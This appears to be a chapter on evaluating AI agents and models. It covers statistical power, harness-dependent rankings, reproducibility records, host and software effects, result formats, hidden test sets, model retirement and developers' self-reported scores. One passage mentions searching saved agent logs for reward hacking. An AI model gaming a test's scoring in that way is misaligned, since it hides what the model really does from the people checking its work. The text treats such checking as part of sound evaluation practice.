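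### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new coding agent is really better than the old one. It first has to accept two risks. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of runs n that each system then needs:

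n ≥ 2 × ((z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest true difference the team wants to detect. The two z values come from the normal curve and are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both systems' averages vary. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a true difference of 2 points, the result is 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, so the team needs nine runs of each system. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each system. Detecting the 2-point difference with 95% power takes 15.

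Teams more often know how many runs they can afford. The same formula, solved for Δ, gives the smallest true difference that they have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Runs of each system | Standard deviation 1.5 (typical of the SWE-bench Verified runs) | Standard deviation 4.0 (the ARC-AGI-3 harness) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 15.8 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 7.1 points |
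| 9 | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |

With one run each and a true difference of 2 points, the worse coding agent would come out ahead about one time in six.

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal curve and that the team knows the standard deviation. The first assumption held up fairly well in the coding study, where 11 of the 12 combinations passed a test for normality, though ten runs are too few to reveal modest departures. The second is more doubtful, because a standard deviation estimated from three or four trial runs can easily be off by half. It is therefore safer to plan for a few more runs than the formula gives.

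Cost is the main reason testers don't do more runs. The cheapest of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $17,332, and nine would have cost about $156,000. Spending that much to confirm a 30-point difference would be a waste of money. But a laboratory that wants to advertise a 2-point lead on a similar test has no cheaper way to establish it, and if it can't pay, it should report the two systems as equal.

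### What more runs cannot fix

Nine runs can show which agent is better at these 500 problems, but most readers want to know which is better at this kind of problem, of which the 500 are only a sample.

If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks in one run, the standard error of the score (the standard deviation expected if the whole test were repeated with newly drawn tasks) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. Part of this error comes from random variation between runs on the same tasks, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. The squares of these two errors add up to the square of the total, which is about 4.8. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for 2.25 of that, and the remaining 2.55 corresponds to an error of about 1.6 points from the choice of tasks.

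Repeating the run shrinks only the first part of the error. Nine runs reduce the total error from 2.2 to 1.7 points, but further runs cannot bring it below 1.6. The tester would need 2,000 tasks to halve the remaining 1.6 points. That estimate is optimistic because it treats the tasks as independent draws from one large pool, and problems from the same software project probably resemble one another.

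The choice of tasks affects a comparison between two agents less than it affects a single agent's score. If both agents attempt the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Some error remains if the problems happen to suit one agent better than the other.

Adding a new task reduces the standard error of an average score more than repeating an old one. With 1,000 attempts by the agent above, running the 500 tasks twice gives a standard error of 1.9 points, while running 1,000 tasks once gives 1.5. Repeats are still necessary when good new tasks are unavailable, when the tester wants to measure pass^k, or when nobody yet knows how much the system's results vary between runs.

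### When the claim is about the model

More runs and more tasks won't help if the ranking depends on the harness. In the 60,000 coding attempts, at temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 4.0 points in a minimal harness called nano-agent (20.4% to 16.4%). It lost by 3.1 points in R2E-Gym (19.2% to 22.3%), even though DeepSWE-preview's developers had used R2E-Gym to train it. Each percentage is an average of ten runs on 500 problems, so random variation between runs is not a plausible explanation.

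Educational testers have long had the same difficulty. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and some pupils do better with certain questions or examiners. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variation in marks among these sources. The tester chooses which source to measure, treats whatever could disturb the comparison as error, and calculates how much the error would shrink with more questions or examiners.

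Hardy and colleagues applied this to agent tests, with models in place of pupils, tasks in place of questions and harnesses in place of examiners. For ranking models on one benchmark, their reliability coefficient is:

reliability = V<sub>M</sub> / (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>MT</sub>/t + V<sub>MH</sub>/h + V<sub>R</sub>/(t × h))

Each V is a variance, the square of a standard deviation, and the test uses t tasks and h harnesses.

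- V<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. It is what the ranking should reflect.
- V<sub>MT</sub> is the variance that arises because some models are better at particular tasks. More tasks average it out.
- V<sub>MH</sub> is the variance that arises because some models do better in particular harnesses, as in the coding example. Only more harnesses average it out.
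- V<sub>R</sub> is everything left over, including the luck of the run.

The formula leaves out the effect of a harness that raises every model's score equally, since it doesn't change their order. That effect would matter a great deal to someone using the score itself, for instance to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Hardy and colleagues found scores considerably less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

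For ranking complete systems, the calculation changes. The buyer of a finished product gets the harness along with the model, so differences between harnesses, and the fit between a model and its harness, count as part of what the test should measure. They move from the error to the top of the fraction. This explains why the study found system rankings so much more reliable than model rankings: 0.94 to 0.99 against 0.15 to 0.84 on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard run from Princeton. Five of the nine show the pattern:

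| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (re-running published research) | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
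| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last column gives the estimate for a benchmark with an unlimited number of similar tasks but the same few harnesses. τ-bench would gain the most, but only 0.10. Online-Mind2Web already has six times as many tasks as τ-bench but ranks models far less reliably.

Suppose, for illustration, that the variance between models is 1 and the variance from the fit between model and harness is 0.5. With unlimited tasks, the terms divided by t vanish, and reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5/h). Adding tasks therefore can't raise reliability above 0.67 with one harness, 0.80 with two or 0.89 with four.

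The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many harnesses a real benchmark would need. If the ceiling of 0.67 for τ-bench's airline tasks reflects its three harnesses equally, reaching 0.80 would take about six. CORE-Bench Hard would need two. Online-Mind2Web would need more than forty, so in practice nobody will be able to rank models with it.

None of these estimates is precise. No benchmark in the analysis had more than three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the model rankings from two harnesses would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online-Mind2Web they got 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so the agreement may be anywhere from almost none to moderate. Repeated runs were too rare for them to separate random variation between runs from the rest of V<sub>R</sub>. The coefficient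 also depends on the models as much as on the benchmark. If all the models on a leaderboard are about equally good, V<sub>M</sub> is small and reliability falls. A benchmark that once ranked models of varied ability well may therefore be unable to separate this year's leaders, even though the test hasn't changed.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A buyer choosing between two finished products does not need to vary the harnesses and can spend the money on tasks that resemble the intended work, attempting each once. When suitable tasks run out, it makes sense to repeat them. Three to five trial runs give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the formula for n then shows whether it is feasible to detect the difference the buyer cares about. If one failure in ten would be unacceptable, a smaller set of tasks with ten attempts at each is more useful than a large set attempted once.

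For claims about models, the second harness is usually the best purchase. Take the invented variances again, and add a variance of 2 for models that suit particular tasks and 3.3 for the remainder (the value that the statistical method of Hardy and colleagues fixes for it). A tester who can afford 100 attempts per model could divide them like this:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for models |
|---|---|---|
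| 100 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.78 |

Spending five times as much on a single harness, with 500 tasks, would raise reliability only to 0.66. The last row shows that it is also possible to use too many harnesses and too few tasks, because ten tasks are not enough to even out the models' particular strengths. The table leaves out the labour of getting another harness to work, which may cost more than the attempts, so two or three harnesses is realistic for most teams. They should differ in ways that matter, such as how they handle memory or tool requests, because two near-copies would produce similar results and add very little information.

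If the claim is broader still, that one model is the better agent across many kinds of work, the budget should be spread over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability for that claim from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, but they calculate that a balanced selection costing about $19,000 would have been about as reliable. Fourteen tasks per benchmark would have cost $8,144 and reached a reliability of about 0.71. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The small test therefore agrees with the large one, though both could be wrong about the models.

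The choice of benchmarks matters more than their number. When Hardy and colleagues left out each of the nine benchmarks in turn, removing CORE-Bench Hard hurt the results most, because it separates the models best. Adding a noisy benchmark helps much less. These findings are of little use to an airline, because an average over web browsing, programming contests and scientific code doesn't show how an agent treats passengers. The airline would do better to spend its whole budget on airline tasks and make no claims about anything else.

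## Recording a test so that another team can repeat it

More tasks and a second harness help other teams only if they can find out exactly what the first team ran, and often they can't. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce studies from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. They analysed 85 papers reporting experiments with language models, 69 of which used models from OpenAI. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the researchers could get only five of those to run. They ran each of the five 15 to 30 times, partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

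The widest gap was in a study of how well models translate code between programming languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, whereas 15 new runs gave a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper named GPT-4 but not the version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The original figure may have been wrong, or the two teams may have used different models, and it's no longer possible to tell which.

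Most of the obstacles had little to do with AI. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little. Eight identified the model only by a phrase such as "ChatGPT", and only 29 gave the temperature. ACM awards a badge to papers with reusable materials, but a year later half of the papers with that badge no longer met its requirements. The researchers covered only two conferences and one company's models, and they chose not to ask the original teams for help that might have made some studies reproducible. Agreement with a published result could also mean very little. In one study they partly reproduced, a measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so a wide range of published values would have counted as a match.

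### A filled-in record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best practice for automated tests in July 2026, building on NIST's draft. The network asks testers to keep full logs and record the model's version and provider, the exact state of the code and every setting. Tests of agents are formally outside the document's scope, although the network expects many of the same practices to apply. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

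Until then, testers of agents have to add entries for the harness, the limits and anything else that affects a long attempt. The table shows how a university team might record an invented test of an airline agent. A "commit" identifies one exact state of a program's code.

| Item | Entry in the invented record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how many airline tasks the system completes in its developer's recommended setup | Readers can judge whether the harness and limits suit the claim |
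| Model and dates | Model K, version 2026-09-14, tested 3–5 November 2026 | One name can cover several versions, and a company may change a model without notice |
| Host | The developer's own API | Hosts can run the same model differently |
| Harness | AirDesk 1.4.2, commit 7c41e9a, keeps private reasoning between steps | Small differences can decide whether a task succeeds |
| Prompts | Full text of the policy, instructions and tool descriptions, saved as files | A summary leaves the other team to guess the wording |
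| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, no other restriction on the choice of tokens, reasoning effort high | These settings change both the average and the spread of scores |
| Limits | 16,000 tokens per reply, 60 turns and 20 minutes per attempt | A tighter limit can turn a slow success into a failure |
| Simulated customer | Model Q, version 2026-06-02, temperature 0.7, instructions saved as files | A more helpful customer makes the tasks easier |
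| Tasks | Airline set 2.0, 48 of 50 tasks, list attached | Scores on different subsets are not comparable |
| Exclusions | Tasks 17 and 32, whose expected answers break the policy; removed before the first scored run | Dropping tasks after seeing the scores can inflate the result |
| Attempts | Five per task, 240 in all; four more stopped with server errors and the team restarted them | Another team might count the errors as failures |
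| Scoring | A program compares the final database with the expected one, commit 19be0d3; no judging model | A corrected scoring rule can change old results |
| Result | 151 of 240 attempts passed (62.9%); the five runs scored 62.5%, 64.6%, 60.4%, 66.7% and 60.4%; 17 tasks passed every time | The other team can see how close its own score should come |
| Logs | Every message, tool request and result from all 244 attempts | Others can check the scoring and look for faults |
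| Interests | The developer supplied free credits and had no say over publication | Readers can allow for possible bias |

If a second model marks the answers, the record also needs that model's version, instructions and logs. Without these, a later team could have every answer the agent gave and still be unable to explain the marks.

Problems excluded from a test are easy to overlook. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%. On the full set, it could score anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. Many of the leads that companies advertise are no larger than this 4.6-point range.

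The record should also cover the settings that the testers tried and discarded. The network advises testers to adjust prompts and settings on one group of tasks and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, that leaves at most 15 for the final score, and a 60% score on 15 tasks has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points. For a small benchmark, it's better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

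### The same model on different hosts

The weights of an open model, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, so many companies host the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested what difference the host makes. It ran several open models, including gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and two versions of Kimi K2, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the host and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by varying amounts. Epoch AI found several kinds of error:

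- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- Some returned empty answers or cut them off before they reached the token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. Others had limits too low for the test, and Epoch AI dropped them. (gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions.)
- A few answers took longer than ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.
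- Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The model therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and, if it still failed, counted it as a wrong answer. It doesn't do this in its regular benchmarking, and doing so makes unreliable hosts look worse. A tester who looks only at the final percentage may count failures the same way without realizing it, and then blame the model for errors caused by a busy server. Hosts also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem for outside testers because they usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

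Hosts may also alter the model itself. Many store its weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money but can reduce accuracy. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B and found that their accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. It links the gap to cheaper, faster versions that use lower precision. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so chance may account for part of the difference.

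Even when a team runs a model on its own machines instead of through an outside host, the score can depend on the software used to run it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on school mathematics problems with Ollama, a popular program for running models, than with the reference software. The order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, but those models had scores that were already far apart. The choice of software is more likely to change the order of two models that are nearly equal.

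The testers should also record whether they used an API or the public chat product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest models available through an API. The companies generally don't reveal exactly which model the chat product uses, so a difference in results could come from the product or from a different model. For the same reason, customers who use only the chat product have difficulty applying a published API score to it.

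The network advises comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap, to detect a degraded host. This comparison is useful for spotting problems, but matching the published scores is a poor goal, because a tester who keeps changing hosts and settings until the scores match will also reproduce any error in the developer's figure.

### Do the prompt and temperature matter?

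GPQA-Diamond is a very simple benchmark, since each task is one question with four possible answers. Even so, Epoch AI found that four widely used testing programs word the prompt differently and set the default temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1.

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by the same amount when it repeated the test without changing anything. A single run of 198 questions with a score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so a 6-point range across several settings is unremarkable. The test was too small to detect an effect of 2 or 3 points, so the prompt may still have a small effect. But the results suggest that, for a modern reasoning model on simple questions, the prompt's wording is a smaller concern than the host or, in agent tests, the harness.

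Older models were more sensitive to the test software. Different teams reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both scores were correct for the software that produced them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why a score needs to be reported with its settings.

### A common format for results

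*Every Eval Ever* is a standard file format for evaluation results and a public collection of results in that format. Each record covers one evaluation run and has up to five blocks. The first records who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and where the result came from. The second identifies the model and how the testers accessed it. The third holds settings such as temperature, and the fourth gives the scores, their scale, and whether higher is better. An optional fifth block holds the individual prompts and answers, including an agent's tool requests.

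The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude most existing results. It also keeps conflicting results side by side, so both LLaMA scores can stay in the collection. Converters translate the output of three common testing programs, so testers don't have to fill in forms by hand. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, but many records were missing details. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged across the 31 source formats with equal weight for each, only 23% of records included the temperature and 27% included the service or platform that ran the model.

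The fifth block is the most useful for finding out why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public set of evaluations from Stanford, and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. On one benchmark, the same instructions had selected different test examples for the two runs because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers that earned a few points. From the averages alone, the team would have known only that the scores differed. Even with the answers, they couldn't always find the cause, because some details of how the official run had served the model were missing.

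### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to audit public reporting. They combined its results with automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks and public data about the models, then matched the different names that sources use for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In June 2026 their corpus held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

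The audit first checked whether each result came with the most basic settings. For ordinary tests, these were only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent tests, the audit also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the results, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits.

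For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, a tiny part of the corpus, there were results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in on average, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' entries. The audit counts a field as missing whenever it is absent from the database, even if, for example, a developer gave the temperature in a footnote and nobody copied it over. Developers may therefore have disclosed somewhat more than the 0.0% suggests.

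The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 items that Reuel and colleagues consider necessary for understanding its results. The median was low mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the automatic tool at that point. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the items and the rest had 11%. Benchmarks without a description may still be well documented in their creators' papers.

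People rarely checked each other's results. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. The audit could compare 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The paper also gives a much lower rate of 7.2%, but that is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party.

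The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. By that rule, Epoch AI's 6-point spread on GPQA-Diamond would count as a disagreement. On a test with 10,000 questions, a 3-point gap would probably be real, but it would fall below the audit's threshold.

Some disagreements may come from matching the wrong names. In a check of 200 examples of each kind, the matching was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of measures. In the audit's example of a large disagreement, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. The audit is strong evidence that readers usually can't reproduce a result from the public data, but much weaker evidence of how often two careful teams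 would disagree.

### Open tasks and hidden tasks

A complete record contains the test itself. Anyone with the logs from a test of an airline agent can read the tasks and work out the expected answers, including a company that collects text from the web to train its next model. Epoch AI says that when agents can search the web during a test, testers also have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

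Keeping the tasks secret prevents such leaks, but it also stops outsiders from checking the benchmark for faults. Outsiders could examine τ-bench's tasks and scoring code, which is how they discovered that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of its airline tasks. If the benchmark had been hidden, only its owner could have found that fault, and might have had little reason to look.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. It says evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The institute would withhold test tasks that could leak into training, attack methods that would help people misuse a model, and dangerous content such as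 questions about making weapons.

What to share also depends on who will receive it. The public should get enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. When the tasks must stay secret, ISED suggests publishing how the testers made and checked them, perhaps with a few artificial examples.

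To address leaks into training, the institute proposes publishing some tasks and holding back the rest. If a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on hidden ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones or very similar ones. The comparison is unreliable if one set is harder than the other, as with the public and semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark's creators therefore need to divide the tasks at random, or test both sets on people or on models that can't have seen either.

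What share of test tasks to keep unpublished is still in dispute. The institute argues that a large share must stay hidden, because developers can use published tasks to generate thousands of similar ones for training. It wants impartial outside bodies to keep the hidden tasks. NIST has begun a programme of this kind, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first phase would accept only a few models and tasks, and that NIST warned against overinterpreting early results.

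Hidden tasks still need to be checked by someone who did not write them. The creators can publish the scoring code and a sample of tasks, let an independent team examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release everything when a new edition replaces the old one. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden file at the start, so that anyone can later confirm that the released tasks are the ones the models were tested on. These steps don't let everyone reproduce the score straight away, but they limit how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

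### After a company retires the model

However well a test is recorded, another team can't repeat it once the model's owner has switched the model off. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the summaries of medical research papers for the names of language models. They found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or had set a retirement date within two years of publication. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after it was retired.

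The count depends on companies' published schedules, which can change. It also leaves out models that companies alter but keep available under the same name. OpenAI says that fixed, dated versions of its models do not change in ways that affect their answers. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to check this but found too few studies that named a dated version. A tester can at least run the same few tasks at the start and end of an evaluation to see whether the results have changed.

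*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how much a team can still check when it has saved the raw outputs. Sarkar asked eight models on a commercial host to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and measured how often each model gave the same list twice. The host withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

The 293 saved outputs still allowed a thorough review of the conclusions. Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and ranked the models each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the best stayed first in only 68%, so the study could identify the worst model but not the best. Merging repeated measurements in another reasonable way changed the results of four of the eight models. The review also found that a tolerance in the analysis code did not match its written description. Of 98 cases, 80 were stable under one reading and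 only 50 under the other.

Other questions remained unanswered. A ninth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, returned no usable answer in 27 attempts. Sarkar suspects that the test program stopped waiting too soon, but the host has retired the model, so nobody can repeat the test there with a longer time limit. Part of the analysis lacked one model's outputs because Sarkar had tested that model before the program began saving outputs.

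With saved logs from an agent test, another team can re-score the attempts with corrected code, recalculate the result with different exclusions and search for reward hacking. If the original team also saved the environment, including its data and software versions, others can replay the agent's actions and confirm that they produce the recorded database. But they can't tell from these records what the agent would have done after a different reply from the customer, or with ten more minutes. They also can't measure the agent's consistency if the original team ran each task only once.

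Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open models for work that must stay reproducible for years, with a copy of the weights stored alongside the paper. The team should also store the software that ran the model, since it can change the score. This works for a scientist who can choose the model, but not for an airline that wants to test a commercial product. Once that product's model is gone, the airline can test its successor on the same tasks. The results may show whether the broader claim still holds, but not whether the old score was right.

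## Checking results that developers report about their own models

The company that makes a new model usually publishes its first scores on the day of release, before anyone outside has had time to repeat the tests. Others who later run the same tests often get similar scores. But developers' scores are frequently unsuitable for the comparisons people make with them, and they leave out a great deal.

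### What only a developer can do

A developer can test versions of a model that never leave the company, and can also read the model's private reasoning. An outside tester may see that an agent cancelled the wrong booking without being able to see why.

Developers also know how they trained a model and can guess which settings will suit it. According to a note on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. The same prompt didn't help o3, an older model. An outside team could have found that out only by trial and error.

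Few outside groups could also afford to test a commercial model as much as OpenAI did for *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026). The company ran o3 64 times and selected 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Everyone who used the benchmark benefited from this work.

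### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own runs. The comparison covered the best model it had tested from each of eight companies, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
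| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

To judge agreement, Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant at the 5% level. GPT-5's result was 0.55 (1.2 / 2.2), and no model's was larger than 1. Epoch AI also looked for signs that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found none. It concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

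The test can detect only large exaggerations, because with these standard errors a developer would have had to overstate its score by 4 to 6 points to fail. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce that, but so could a slight, widespread tendency to report the better of two runs. An average overstatement of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Comparing the answers question by question would make the test more sensitive, because both sides used the same 198 questions and part of the standard error comes from the choice of questions.

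GPQA-Diamond also needs no harness, so the match doesn't carry over to agent benchmarks, whose scores depend heavily on the harness. For these models, though, it rules out the possibility that developers made up their scores. At least one government evaluator relies on such scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to confirm that it had configured the model correctly on cloud-based processors (CAISI, 2026).

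### Accurate scores that don't compare

OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it listed the 23 problems it had left out. For an earlier model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had also calculated the score with all 23 problems counted as failures, which lowered it from 54.6% to 52.1%. The same calculation lowers GPT-5's score to 71.5%.

According to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI fixed the technical issue in September 2025 and began reporting results on all 500 problems. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that release as 72.8%. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 restored problems, so leaving them out had raised its score by about 2 points. Variation between runs could account for much of that difference.

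Leaving out problems doesn't always change a score much. Epoch AI skips 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines. Its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the effect using another team's public results for GPT-5 mini. Without those problems, the model would have scored 59.8% instead of 59.9%. Readers can make this kind of estimate only if the tester names the skipped problems, as OpenAI did.

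Setups also change between releases of the same company's models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on abandoning SWE-bench Verified, traces changes in how three companies ran that benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then went back to 5 runs for Opus 4.7, with reasoning set to maximum. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3, and OpenAI averaged 4 for o3-mini.

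Changing the number of runs in an average affects only its precision. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error is about 0.7 points for an average of 5 runs and 0.3 points for an average of 25. Removing a tool or turning on reasoning, however, changes the system being tested, so the difference in scores between two releases no longer measures only the improvement in the model.

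How a company counts attempts can also change what a score means. On the AIME mathematics competition, according to the essay, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for o1 and the most common of 8 for o3, but for GPT-5 it apparently stopped using votes and gave the model tools. A vote among many answers usually scores higher than a single answer, and it costs more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* warns against comparing AIME scores obtained with tools to those obtained without them, but a chart that puts the bars side by side encourages readers to do so.

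Improving a test can make its scores impossible to compare between developers. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, OpenAI found that the usual grading model, GPT-4o, often marked answers wrongly, so it switched to o3-mini. The new scores are probably more accurate, but they aren't comparable with the scores other companies got from the old grader.

The essay gives a mundane explanation for much of this. The weeks before a release are hectic, some runs fail, and the company reports the results it has. Outside evaluators also change their setups. When Epoch AI overhauled its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Developers should do the same when they change their setups.

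### Choosing which tests to report

A company can also mislead readers without changing a test, by choosing which scores to put first. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement for developers featured τ²-bench's telecom tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 58.2%. The full table at the end of the page also includes the airline tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 62.6% and o3 64.8%. OpenAI published both results, but an airline that read only the main text would have expected a large improvement, while the table suggests none for its kind of work.

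CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set of nine benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished programming test, it scored 44% compared with 60%.

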